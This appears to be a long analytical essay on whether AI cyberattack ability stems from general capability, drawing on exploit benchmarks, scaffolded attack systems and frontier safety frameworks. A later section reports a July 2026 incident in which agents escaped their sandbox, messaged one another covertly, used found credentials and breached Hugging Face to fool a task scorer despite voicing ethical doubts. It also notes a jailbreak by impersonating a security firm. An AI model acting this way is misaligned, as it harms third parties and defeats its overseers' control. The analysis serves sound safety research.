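The premise is easier to miss in work on less ambitious attacks. RAND uses the language of uplift to present its agent test as a finding about people, concluding that offensive cyber capabilities are now within reach of novices and that anyone who can install Claude Code can solve the test's challenges. This is a fair statement about access, but it is true only because Claude Code can plan the work and recover from most failures without the novice. Some people in the human trial seem to have learned basic skills from their chatbots, whereas a novice can start Claude Code and wait for it to finish without learning anything.

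## Whether attack skill depends on general capability

According to R4, an intrusion takes planning, recovery and adaptation, which are general abilities. That may describe how today's AI systems hack rather than what hacking requires. Developers may have produced good attackers only by building models that are good at many things, even if a much narrower system could do the same job. Studying where the best models get their skill can help explain today's systems, but finding out what hacking requires would take evidence from narrower attackers.

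### Anthropic's claim about Mythos Preview

Anthropic has made the most direct claim about where attack skill comes from. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that the company did not explicitly train the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities, and that these skills "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". If this is right, R4 has strong support, because Anthropic improved the model's attack skill while trying to make it better at programming.

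The improvement Carlini and colleagues were explaining is large. Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, turned flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. They also ran both models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash each run caused. Opus 4.6 never took full control of a program, while Mythos Preview did so ten times.

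Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, reported similar gains on two university-led benchmarks. *ExploitBench* (2026) uses 41 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It divides exploiting each one into 16 capabilities, the highest of which is running any code the attacker chooses. *ExploitGym* (2026) has 898 tasks, of which 520 come from ordinary applications, 193 from the Linux kernel and the rest from V8.

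| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits | 2 | 181 |
| Full control of an open-source program | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitBench: running any code, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym: successful exploits, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |

These tests cover only part of an attack. In three of the four, the model starts with a flaw that someone has already found, and none requires moving through a network. *ExploitBench* also provides some of the planning, because its prompt tells the model not to give up and to aim each new attempt at the next capability it hasn't reached. That advice would help a person who struggles to break a problem into parts or gives up easily.

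Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, but it gave the full transcripts to the ExploitBench researchers, who verified them. Nobody outside the company can check the training claim this way, because that would require knowing what the training data contained and which tasks Anthropic rewarded the model for completing.

The word "explicitly" also leaves open how much related material the model was trained on. Many write-ups of old exploits are public, and Carlini and colleagues don't claim that Mythos Preview had seen none of them. They preferred to test it on undiscovered flaws because a model may remember the solution to a known one. A company could also train a model heavily on debugging and patching without counting any of it as training in attack, although that work also involves finding exactly how a program goes wrong.

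That overlap weakens the claim as support for R4, even if the claim is true. Writing an exploit is a kind of programming, so it isn't very surprising that better programmers are better at it. That link is weak evidence about whether skill transfers to more distant work, such as accounting.

A developer could test the emergence claim properly by training two models that are identical except that one sees no security material, then comparing how well they attack. No company has published such a comparison for a model of this size. Until one does, the claim is a plausible report from people who know the training process and have an interest in how others see it.

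### The general-capability factor

Benchmark scores provide evidence that doesn't depend on developers' own claims. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the subjects have little in common. The research organisation Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 for those from the same category.

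Researchers use principal component analysis (PCA) to measure how much of this pattern a single number can capture. They first rescale the scores so that every benchmark has the same average and spread. The first principal component is then the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most, and each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. If the first component accounts for much of the variation and gives every benchmark a positive weight, it is a general-capability factor, a single dimension on which some models are better than others.

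A simplified case shows what the percentages mean. If there are K benchmarks and every pair has the same positive correlation r, the first component's share of the variance is:

Share = [1 + (K − 1)r] / K

With 20 benchmarks, the share is 5% if they are unrelated (r = 0) and 52.5% if r = 0.5. The formula uses only the correlations, so a large share is not evidence about what causes them.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies PCA to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 39 benchmarks into one score. The first component captures about half the variance, and its weights are all positive and fairly even. The second component is much weaker and only borderline significant. It gives positive weight to tests in which a model acts as an agent, such as doing office work at a simulated company, operating a desktop computer and building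 factories in the game Factorio. It gives negative weight to tests of vision and to the hardest mathematics. The component is called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's models score highest on it.

Epoch AI offers two possible explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, and everything else improves with it. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one. The abilities improve together only because customers want models that can do everything and developers have the money to build them.

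School test scores are ambiguous in a similar way. French and chemistry scores will correlate across a mixed group of ages because pupils with more years of schooling tend to know more of both subjects, but this doesn't show that learning French improves a pupil's chemistry.

The difference matters a lot for R4. If the link is deep, a model that can plan its way through an unfamiliar network will almost certainly be able to plan other work too. If the link is contingent, today's models may have both skills only because someone paid to develop both, and a criminal group could pay to develop just one.

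Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics, which suggests limits to how far the training generalised. Developers also spend heavily on training tasks for particular industries, which would make less sense if improving one ability improved them all. Epoch AI admits that neither point is conclusive, since such training might still generalise well.

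The second component also fits a position between the two extremes. Office work, operating a computer and playing Factorio require different knowledge, but all three require the model to take many actions, see what happens and adjust. If scores on these tasks rise together while scores on advanced mathematics lag behind, there may be an agentic ability that is broader than any one job but narrower than general intelligence. That would be close to step 3 on the scale, competence that transfers across digital tasks. But I wouldn't rely much on this component, because it is borderline and dominated by one company's models. Also, neither of Epoch AI's lists of the main weights includes a hacking test.

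### Size, time and small samples

The factor might also be largely a stand-in for model size rather than a measure of ability, as Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Bigger models do better on almost everything, so in an analysis that leaves size out, its effect will show up as a common factor. When Kearns accounted for size separately in his statistical model, the dominant factor disappeared.

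This counts against a single mysterious ability inside the models, but it doesn't support the contingent explanation much. If making a model bigger improves both its hacking and its accountancy, with no separate work on either, then anyone who builds models that way gets both skills together. One skill might improve without the other once developers get most of their progress from specialised training instead.

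Time causes a similar problem, because later models are better at nearly everything. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the first component explained 90% of the variance across five benchmarks. The share fell to 77% after the paper removed the steady improvement associated with release dates. The ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks then averaged 0.71, which also gives 77% in the formula above. The trend over time therefore accounts for some of the factor but far from all of it.

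Krakauer also argues that the factor is weakening as developers release specialised reasoning models. Its share on four benchmarks peaked at 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024, and was 64% for those released from September 2024. A weakening factor would matter for R4 because it would mean that ability is becoming less general as it grows. But the 64% comes from four models, and when he added models one at a time in order of release, the first component's share stayed above 90%. His full analysis covers 39 models with more than half the scores missing, and he calls the results provisional, so the "fall" in the title is still a hypothesis.

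Krakauer also cites a larger analysis by Ilić and Gignac, who found that a general factor explained about 66% of the variance across 591 models. They preferred to call this factor general achievement rather than intelligence because they found little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Chollet has much the same worry about skill acquired through training. The worry applies most to adaptation during an intrusion.

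### Where hacking fits

None of this shows that hacking depends on the general factor. The clearest direct evidence comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which calculated a general-capability score for 26 chat models from 12 ordinary benchmarks. It compared this with the models' scores on a test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, where more knowledge gives a lower score. The correlation was −0.86, so the more capable models also tended to know considerably more that an attacker could use.

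In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 23 tasks from eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found that one component explained 95.25% of the variance in scores. That figure is very high, but the models ranged from small ones with 8 billion parameters to leading commercial ones, and almost any test will separate models that different. They also found that a single choice about how to run or mark a test could change a model's score by more than 80 percentage points. Because every benchmark was about security, the result can't show whether the component reflects general capability or just knowledge of security.

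Both studies also measured answers to questions rather than attacks, so they are better evidence about U3, the premise that a model supplies knowledge, than about R4.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) measures attack skill more directly. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, mostly tests of writing exploits, into a single score called the Cyber-ECI. On this score, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

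The seven-month lead shows that hacking skill jumped, but testing R4 requires comparing it with the model's lead on the general index, and Epoch AI doesn't report the two together. If Mythos Preview was also about seven months ahead on the general index, its hacking improved no faster than its other abilities, as Anthropic's account would suggest. If it was on trend in general and ahead only in cyber, something specific to cyber probably helped, whether Anthropic intended it or not. A general lead of four or five months would be weak evidence either way, because it falls well inside the interval for the cyber lead.

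The same analysis also suggests that cyber skill has distinct parts. Mythos Preview was clearly much better than earlier models at writing exploits. Epoch AI was less sure that it was much better at finding vulnerabilities, since older models were already good at that and companies were suddenly spending far more on searching for them. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. An improvement in a single general ability should improve both skills, though perhaps not equally, and a skill already near its ceiling has less room to improve.

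One case in Epoch AI's sources fits the deep explanation less well. Google released Gemini 3 with a table showing that it led on nineteen varied benchmarks. Yet Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the attacks in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-step scenarios, whereas Mythos Preview later completed 29.2%. Broad excellence therefore didn't guarantee success at an extended attack. However, a model can come close to succeeding on a hard test and still score zero, and Mythos Preview was a later model, so Gemini 3 Pro may have been only slightly short of the general ability required.

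### Small models and isolated code

If hacking doesn't need much general capability, weaker models should be able to do it with the right help. Stanislav Fort claims something close to this in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort founded AISLE, a company whose system finds and patches vulnerabilities using whichever models work best. He took vulnerabilities that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview and gave the relevant code to small, cheap models.

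Fort tried eight models, and all of them spotted the flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. A subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. One small model worked out the whole chain of reasoning behind it, and a second worked out part of it. The rankings also changed completely from task to task. Qwen3 32B rated the FreeBSD flaw's severity perfectly but labeled the vulnerable OpenBSD code robust. Fort concludes that a company's advantage comes from the system around the model, not the model itself.

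This conclusion would suit AISLE commercially, but Fort is open about the limits of the test. His team had already isolated the vulnerable function, told the models about its surroundings, and in the OpenBSD case hinted at the type of error. The models had no tools and made no attacks. A real search would first have to find the function among thousands of files, and his test left that work out.

The models also did badly when he gave them the repaired FreeBSD code. Only one recognised it as safe in all three runs, and several reported a vulnerability every time. A model that answers "vulnerable" to both versions has technically found the flaw, but its answer doesn't help distinguish flawed code from safe code. An attacker who relied on it would waste most of their time on flaws that don't exist, unless another part of the system could check the model's reports.

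Fort replies that a good scaffold would isolate the code and do the checking. He has a point, because Anthropic's own setup does some of this. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview rank each file by how likely it was to contain a flaw, assigned different files to different agents, and ran a final agent to filter the reports. Mythos Preview's results therefore also depend partly on its scaffold. But the model did the ranking and filtering itself, whereas people chose the code in Fort's test.

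The small models did worst when they had to invent a technique. To exploit the FreeBSD flaw, Mythos Preview needed to deliver more than 1,000 bytes of attack code but had room for only about 304, so it split the code across 15 requests. Fort explained the size problem to the small models and asked for a solution. None thought of splitting the code that way. Some suggested plausible alternatives, including a much shorter attack, but nobody tested them. Fort accepts that the strongest models may be better at this kind of creative engineering, though he expects that tools would narrow the gap.

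So in AISLE's test the general competence had mostly not become unnecessary. People had supplied it before the models saw the code.

### When designers do part of the planning

Systems that run whole attacks with weaker models pose a more serious challenge to R4. *Incalmo* (2025) describes tests on 40 simulated networks, where leading models using the best existing techniques mostly failed. They chose irrelevant tasks, issued wrong commands, lost track of what they had gained, and filled their limited memory with useless information. These are failures of planning and recovery more than of security knowledge.

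The Incalmo system takes much of this work away from the model. The model makes high-level decisions about what to do next and hands each task to a specialised agent, while other services support the operation. Successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost no more than $15. Even small models such as Haiku 3.5 succeeded on most of the networks, and how the designers divided the work made more difference than the size of the model.

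Frydman and colleagues found a comparable effect in defence. In their experiment, a team of agents was more than four times as likely as a single agent running the same model to produce a useful change to a network's defences. They attribute about three-quarters of the gain to giving each agent a separate role and the rest to a loop in which one agent criticised another's work. That loop is a form of error recovery that the designers built in before the agents saw any particular problem.

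Incalmo reduces the general competence that the model needs. A critic of R4 can fairly say that an attacker with good engineering could succeed with a model nobody would call generally intelligent. But the model still has to choose targets and revise its plans as it learns about the network, and Haiku 3.5 is a small general-purpose model. Incalmo's designers decided in advance which kinds of action an attack was likely to need. If a network requires an action they didn't provide for, a model that can only give high-level commands may have no way to carry it out, and success will again depend on what the model can do on its own.

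A model seems to need less general capability when its designers can foresee more of the attack. Ordinary company networks are probably similar enough for criminals to attack them with a narrower model. Such a model is much less useful against an organisation with unusual systems, or with defenders who change the network during the attack.

### Attackers without a general model

The clearest examples of attack skill without general capability predate today's language models. In 2016 the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven machines found, exploited and patched flaws in one another's software without human help. The winner, Mayhem, came from a team led by David Brumley, who later helped build ExploitBench. Mayhem relied on fuzzing and on symbolic execution, which calculates which inputs will send a program down a particular path.

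Mayhem shows that a machine without general intelligence can find and exploit flaws by highly specialised search. It couldn't write an email, and it couldn't have used a stolen design. But the contest's designers had made the problem much easier. The programs ran on an operating system built for the contest, with only seven system calls (the requests a program can make of its operating system), and the rules fixed what counted as success. When Mayhem then played against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference, it came last.

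Planning an attack inside a network can also be automated without a general model. In *Simulated Penetration Testing* (2015), Jörg Hoffmann reviewed programs that plan attacks on a company's network so that the company can fix its weak points. Security firms had sold such planners since 2010. The planners could find dangerous combinations of known vulnerabilities that people had missed, but like the pure planner discussed earlier, they did not account for how little a real attacker knows at the start.

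Hoffmann described a range of harder versions of the problem, in which the attacker is uncertain and has to act to learn. At the far end is a realistic simulation of a human hacker, and he remarked that the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, could be seen as just one part of that. This makes sense, because human hackers deceive people as well as break into computers. How general an attacker has to be therefore depends on the version of the problem, and R4 is most plausible for the versions with the most uncertainty.

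The designers of Mayhem and the planners supplied most of the general competence by choosing the problem, describing it in terms the machine could handle and removing the surprises. Attack agents trained by reinforcement learning depend less on their designers for a plan, because they learn one from experience. But Frydman and colleagues note that these agents are hard to transfer from one environment to another. They are therefore at step 2 at best, and perhaps below it if their plan fits only the network they trained on.

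### Models trained to specialise

A small language model trained on security tasks would combine specialised training with some of a general model's flexibility. Berriche and colleagues tested four such models, three of them with only about 8 billion parameters. Specialised training didn't guarantee an advantage, even on questions about security. When the researchers standardised the marking, all four models fell three to seven places in a ranking of ten on one benchmark, though some rose on others. These benchmarks tested question answering, so they can't show how well the models would attack a network.

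These specialists also began as general models. Their developers took models already trained on a broad range of text and trained them further on security material, so they are not evidence that a model can learn to hack without general training.

However, a system that owes some of its skill to general training may end up competent in only one domain. Suppose a criminal group trains a small general model on thousands of simulated intrusions until it can handle networks it hasn't seen but is useless for office work. None of the evidence here rules out such a system, and Incalmo's success with small models makes it more plausible.

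R4 is therefore too strong if it means that an attacker must be good at other digital work. A targeted intrusion into an unfamiliar network requires planning, recovery and adaptation, but designers can supply some of that, and the rest could in principle be specific to networks. R4 is more plausible as a claim about how developers get these abilities today. On the AISI ranges, where agents have only a simple scaffold, all the systems known to have completed a whole attack run on general-purpose models. AISI sets out to test such models, so their success can't show that a specialist system would fail. But it does mean that the attackers we currently have most reason to worry about have general agentic competence, whether or not the attack needed all of it.

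## Which general-intelligence premises return and which do not

The agents that can now complete an intrusion run on general-purpose models, so they are competent at more than hacking. This brings back only part of the general-intelligence argument, because a person who sends an agent after a target supplies some of what had to be assumed about machines in G1 to G5.

| Premise | General-intelligence argument | Attack by a human's agent |
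|---|---|---|
| G1 | Broad ability, on something like one scale | Competence that transfers across digital tasks |
| G2 | Ability above the human level | Not needed: a capable criminal team's level is enough |
| G3 | Systems that pursue goals themselves | Pursuit of a goal that a person has set |
| G4 | Goals that conflict with ours | Not needed |
| G5 | Systems that improve themselves | Not needed |

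### How much ability the argument needs

A warning about a system trained only for intrusions would require only step 2 on the scale, competence in one domain. But most warnings are about general-purpose models that anyone can rent. Developers train these models mainly for ordinary work, and the reason to expect the next one to be a better attacker is that skill at programming and troubleshooting carries over to breaking into networks. Without that transfer, an attack tool would exist only if someone had set out to build one.

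A criminal operation also includes work that isn't hacking, such as renting servers, deciding which files are valuable and negotiating a ransom. The broad warning therefore needs step 3, competence that transfers across digital tasks. It doesn't need the rest of G1, so someone can accept the warning without ranking agents on one scale of intelligence or assuming that an agent good at computer work could also raise a child.

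G2 does not return, because people of ordinary ability already break into companies. Even the agents that Ee and colleagues warn about need only match a team of experienced human hackers. A thousand agents working day and night would have the speed and numbers that Bostrom's book treats as possible forms of superintelligence, but he also requires superiority across a very wide range of domains. Agents that outdo a criminal gang only at intrusions could shut down a hospital's network without meeting that standard.

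### A goal that someone else sets

An agent that waited for each command would leave the planning to its user. The argument therefore requires a weak form of G3, in which the agent keeps working towards an objective through setbacks and sets itself smaller objectives along the way. It needs no further objectives. The man who breached fourteen companies chose the aim of getting in, but his instructions were often vague, so his agents decided much of what to do.

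The distinction becomes less clear as instructions become vaguer. Someone who tells an agent only to make money leaves it to choose the crime and the victim. Even then, the agent starts because a person told it to, so the argument doesn't have to predict what the agent would do without instructions.

The argument does not need G4 because the conflict is between the attacker and the victim. An agent that does exactly what its user wants is ideal for an attacker, so making agents more obedient to their users does nothing to prevent this kind of attack. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, similarly covers harmful actions that the model takes autonomously and excludes intentional misuse.

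A warning about this year's attacks also doesn't need G5, the premise that the agent will improve itself. The models that completed AISI's ranges wrote and repaired their own tools, but this didn't change the models themselves. Self-improvement would matter to a forecast of how soon agents will outclass the best defenders.

### Two meanings of "general"

Müller and Cannon (2021) object in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the meaning of "intelligence" changes partway through the general-intelligence argument, from general intelligence to merely instrumental intelligence.

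Müller and Cannon's argument depends on the idea of a frame, which is roughly what a system treats as relevant to its problem. A chess program considers moves on a board. To threaten humanity, it would have to leave that frame and realise that it could win more games by seizing the electricity supply or killing its opponents. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They argue that a machine able to widen its frame as the general does should also be able to ask whether its goal is worth pursuing, and that it would be arbitrary for its thinking to stop just before that question.

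An argument about autonomous attacks can go wrong in much the same way:

- An agent that breaks into unfamiliar networks has general competence.
- A system with general competence can do almost anything that a capable person can do.
- So an agent that breaks into unfamiliar networks can do almost anything that a capable person can do.

No single meaning of "general competence" makes the first two premises both plausible. The first is plausible if the term means planning, recovering and adapting inside networks (step 2). The second is plausible only if it means something near human-level general intelligence (step 4).

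A writer can avoid this by naming the step and keeping to it. At step 3, the conclusion is only that the agent can probably do other digital work as well. The evidence for that has to come from tests of such work, since an intrusion alone can't provide it. Goals need the same care. "Pursues a goal" describes both an agent that carries out a criminal's order and one that has plans of its own, so a writer can easily start with the first and end up discussing the second.

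Müller and Cannon might also ask why an agent that can navigate an unfamiliar network wouldn't question its orders. Agents do sometimes refuse, because developers train them to. But GTG-1002 got past Claude's refusals by posing as a security firm, and the misuse argument requires only that some capable agents do what criminals ask. The orthogonality thesis is a much stronger claim, because it covers more or less every combination of intelligence and goal. Müller and Cannon themselves accept the more modest worry, concluding that highly capable instrumental AI could cause significant damage "if designed or used badly".

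### Objections that carry over

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make two familiar objections to talk of general intelligence. They doubt that intelligence is well defined, let alone measurable on a single scale. They also think that power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters for AI's effects.

The complaint about scales barely weakens the limited form of G1. Step 3 is the claim that some abilities carry over from one digital task to another, which could be true even if no single number summarised them. The statistical evidence is compatible with this, since one component captures only about half the variance in benchmark scores. The complaint does count against estimating an agent's chances against a particular company from its rank on a general index, since Gemini 3 Pro ranked high and still failed all of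 Irregular's attack scenarios.

Unevenness is a more serious problem. An intrusion can fail at the agent's weakest stage, so a high average can make an uneven agent look more dangerous than it is. In an invented example, an agent has a 99% chance of getting through each of four stages and a 20% chance of getting through the other. It completes the attack about 19% of the time. An agent with the same average, but an 83.2% chance at every stage, would complete it about 40% of the time.

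The best reply is that attackers can work around a weakness. If the agent is weak at getting in, a criminal can buy a stolen password and leave the agent to do the rest, which it would manage about 96% of the time. A criminal who doesn't care which company to rob can also look for one where the agent's weakness doesn't matter. Neither option helps much against a particular organisation that is well defended throughout, so the objection still mostly holds in that case.

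Narayanan and Kapoor's point about power is harder to answer. An agent with no network connection or computing time can't attack anyone, however competent it is. But a competent intruder is good at getting access. A stolen administrator's password gives control over every machine that accepts it, so competence turns into power more directly on a network than in politics or business. The misuse argument also requires far less power than Bostrom's did, since disabling a hospital's computers for a week doesn't require control over humanity. The objection still holds in part, because the harm that follows from access doesn't depend only on the agent's competence. The same agent may disrupt a company with good backups for an afternoon and put another out of business.

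### Why fraud is closer than laboratory work

The limited form of G1 supports some worries about misuse better than others. It supports worries about fraud fairly well, because fraud resembles intrusion. A fraudster researches a victim, sends messages, reads the replies, changes the story when the victim has doubts, and moves the money, nearly all of it on a computer. A failed attempt sets the fraudster back very little, and an agent can make many attempts at once. Lukošiūtė and Swanda argued that writing the emails was probably not what limited phishers in 2023. An agent that also handled the replies, the false websites and the accounts would take over much more of the work.

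Some of that work would still be hard to automate. Banks check identities, and criminals often rely on other people to withdraw the money. Reading a suspicious person also takes different skills from reading an error message, so success on a cyber range is only weak evidence that an agent would be good at fraud.

Agents are further from carrying out a biological attack on their own than a cyberattack. An agent could help plan the order of laboratory work and explain why a step had failed, but a person still has to obtain the materials, handle the cells and wait days for the result. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, few novices completed the core tasks even with models to advise them. Agents that controlled laboratory robots would narrow this gap, but until they can do so reliably, a misuse argument about pathogens still requires U4, the assumption that the human attacker can do the rest.

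### An attack that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a human attacker setting the goal. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI traces the incident to a routine test of two models on ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 hacking tasks, with some safeguards switched off. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, did most of the damage. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part.

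OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without access to the public internet. The agents found a way to leave one another messages, got onto the internet, and used login credentials they found there. Between 11 and 13 July, they gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded private code and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

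METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer for their tasks worked. Each agent had to exploit a given weakness in a program and retrieve a flag, but some of the tasks were impossible. The agents worked out what the flags must be without exploiting anything, and could have passed by submitting them. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained a flag, so they looked for ways to fool it.

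OpenAI says instead that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, and Fortune (2026) gave much the same account in July. The accounts differ mostly in emphasis, and in both the agents broke in to pass a test. METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other runs.

This doesn't refute the claim that misuse arguments can leave out G4 and the stronger form of G3, because that claim is about attacks that a person orders. But the incident does show that similar harm can occur without a human attacker, and an argument about that kind of harm relies more heavily on both premises. While working on their assigned task, the agents formed the goal of breaking into another company, even though their instructions told them to use only the specified weakness. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident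 and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The conflict in G4 therefore appeared in the means the agents chose, although the task itself was not sinister.

Agents with the small aim of passing a test sought credentials, internet access and control of other machines, which are useful for many purposes. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts something like this. In METR's sample, 66 of the 100 agents showed a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials. Agents gave up self-preservation, another of Bostrom's convergent goals, more easily. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances so that the others could learn from the results.

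The incident also weakens a reassurance in *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system with badly distorted behaviour would fail in less critical settings long before anyone gave it access to consequential decisions. These agents gained access to Hugging Face's systems without anyone giving it to them. Narayanan and Kapoor were partly right, however, since there were earlier failures. OpenAI reports that in May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board. In late June, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test and decided they didn't need to stop it.

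### What the agents thought about it

The agents looked well beyond one program, first to the scorer and then to another company's servers. They are therefore a fair test of the suspicion that a machine able to think that broadly would also question what it was doing. Many of them did question it. METR found that agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part, and another kept using its stolen access but avoided deleting or restarting machines.

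Yet more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. The agents could produce ethical thoughts, but these rarely changed what they did. Müller and Cannon consider that a machine could have moral insight without moral motivation, but say that anyone relying on this possibility would have to argue for it. The incident is some evidence for it, though a sentence about ethics in an agent's reasoning may fall well short of moral insight.

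The agents' behaviour also offers some support for the limited form of G1. To work as a group, they assigned tasks, recruited volunteers, set up mailboxes and veto rules, and eventually signed messages to prevent impersonation. Most of this is closer to office administration than to hacking. They sometimes coordinated badly. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied. The research model had also been trained in collaboration, so this is only modest evidence of competence at work that nobody had prepared it for.

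### Whether the goals would have lasted

A lasting goal is one that an agent would keep after its task ended or bring to a quite different task. Most of the evidence suggests that the agents' goals depended on the test. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. If the agents had arrived wanting to break into companies, those with solvable tasks would probably have shown more interest.

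One of the main coordinating agents also seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when other agents found no connection between the company's systems and the test. The record of that agent ends soon afterwards, so METR can't be sure. After the incident, OpenAI found that running a model with the instructions and software of OpenAI's ordinary products could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold. Behaviour that changes so much with the setting doesn't seem to come from a fixed aim, although an agent hiding such an aim might also behave well when told to.

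The agents' willingness to sacrifice their own chances is harder to explain as a way of completing their tasks. Many recruits had little of their computing budget left, and one with a very large budget agreed only after reasoning that its own chances might already be close to zero. But volunteers often wrote that they wanted to help their peers, which did nothing for their own tasks. OpenAI thinks the habit of collaborating through improvised channels grew out of training with an official collaboration tool. Its review also found that cheating became more common during training, partly because it sometimes earned a reward. In an unrelated exercise, an agent that had no proper way to give a social media post a required time took control of its machine to set it. The agents' readiness to go out of bounds when blocked persisted even as their tasks and aims changed.

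A project can also outlast any agent working on it. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a successor with the same task and a larger budget. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems. No single agent needed a lasting goal for this, because the message board and the files preserved the work.

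None of this rules out lasting goals. The agents in the attack had the same kind of task, so a shared aim could have come from the task or from the model. Many of them, including the most important coordinators, stopped abruptly early on 12 July, and nobody saw what they would have done if they had succeeded. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Its researchers had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse most of it, and they found that it often accepted the agents' point of view uncritically.

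Evidence from another company fits the same pattern. Three months before the incident, Anthropic reported that it had seen no sign of unexpected coherent goals while monitoring Mythos Preview's training, but that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. Anthropic was assessing its own model, and it relied partly on earlier models' inability to hide such goals. It gave that argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was much more capable.

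Goals that an agent forms while pursuing a task could also matter in ordinary misuse. On their way to Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took over a third party's application on a cloud service and used it as a base. A criminal who aims an agent at one company may therefore hit others without meaning to. The misuse argument doesn't depend on this, but a damage estimate that counts only the intended victim could be too low.

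## What follows for risk thresholds, tests and safeguards

AI companies and legislators have had to decide what counts as a dangerous level of cyber capability. They can define it by how much a model helps a human attacker or by what it can do alone. Their choice affects which tests they need and which safeguards could work.

### How Google DeepMind merged its cyber levels

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had one cyber level for autonomy and another for helping an attacker. By late 2025, the framework had only the second.

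| Version | Autonomy level | Level for helping an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | "fully automating opportunistic cyberattacks on organizations with a limited security posture" | "enabling an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks" |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Makes whole attacks on weakly defended organisations drastically cheaper, "e.g. through full automation" | Cuts the cost of high-impact attacks to a tenth or less |
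| 3.0, September 2025, and 3.1, April 2026 | None | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" |

Version 1.0 also had a risk domain called Autonomy, for models able to act and use tools flexibly "over long time horizons and across many domains", which is close to general agentic competence. A model reached the threshold if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. Google DeepMind worried that such a model's adaptability would let it do harm in many ways. The company therefore stated a premise about general competence here, but not in its cyber levels.

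Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) dropped this domain because, according to a footnote, a new section on misalignment covered most of the advanced risk. Version 3.0 also removed the cyber autonomy level. The premise remains in the guidance for testers, which in every version includes evaluating "cross-cutting capabilities" such as agency and tool use.

After the merger, an agent that could carry out severe attacks would still cross the remaining level, because it would give uplift to any novice who started it. But the remaining level covers only high-impact attacks, while the old autonomy level concerned attacks on weakly defended organisations. The fourteen company breaches that one man carried out with coding agents were probably much closer to the old level than to the remaining one. Many small attacks could add up to severe harm, although the Frontier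 Model Forum treats how to count uplift spread over many novices as an open question.

Uplift means help given to someone, so the cyber level also fits badly with attacks that nobody ordered. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers those under a separate level, for models whose stealth and situational awareness are good enough that the company can't rule out their "significantly undermining human control".

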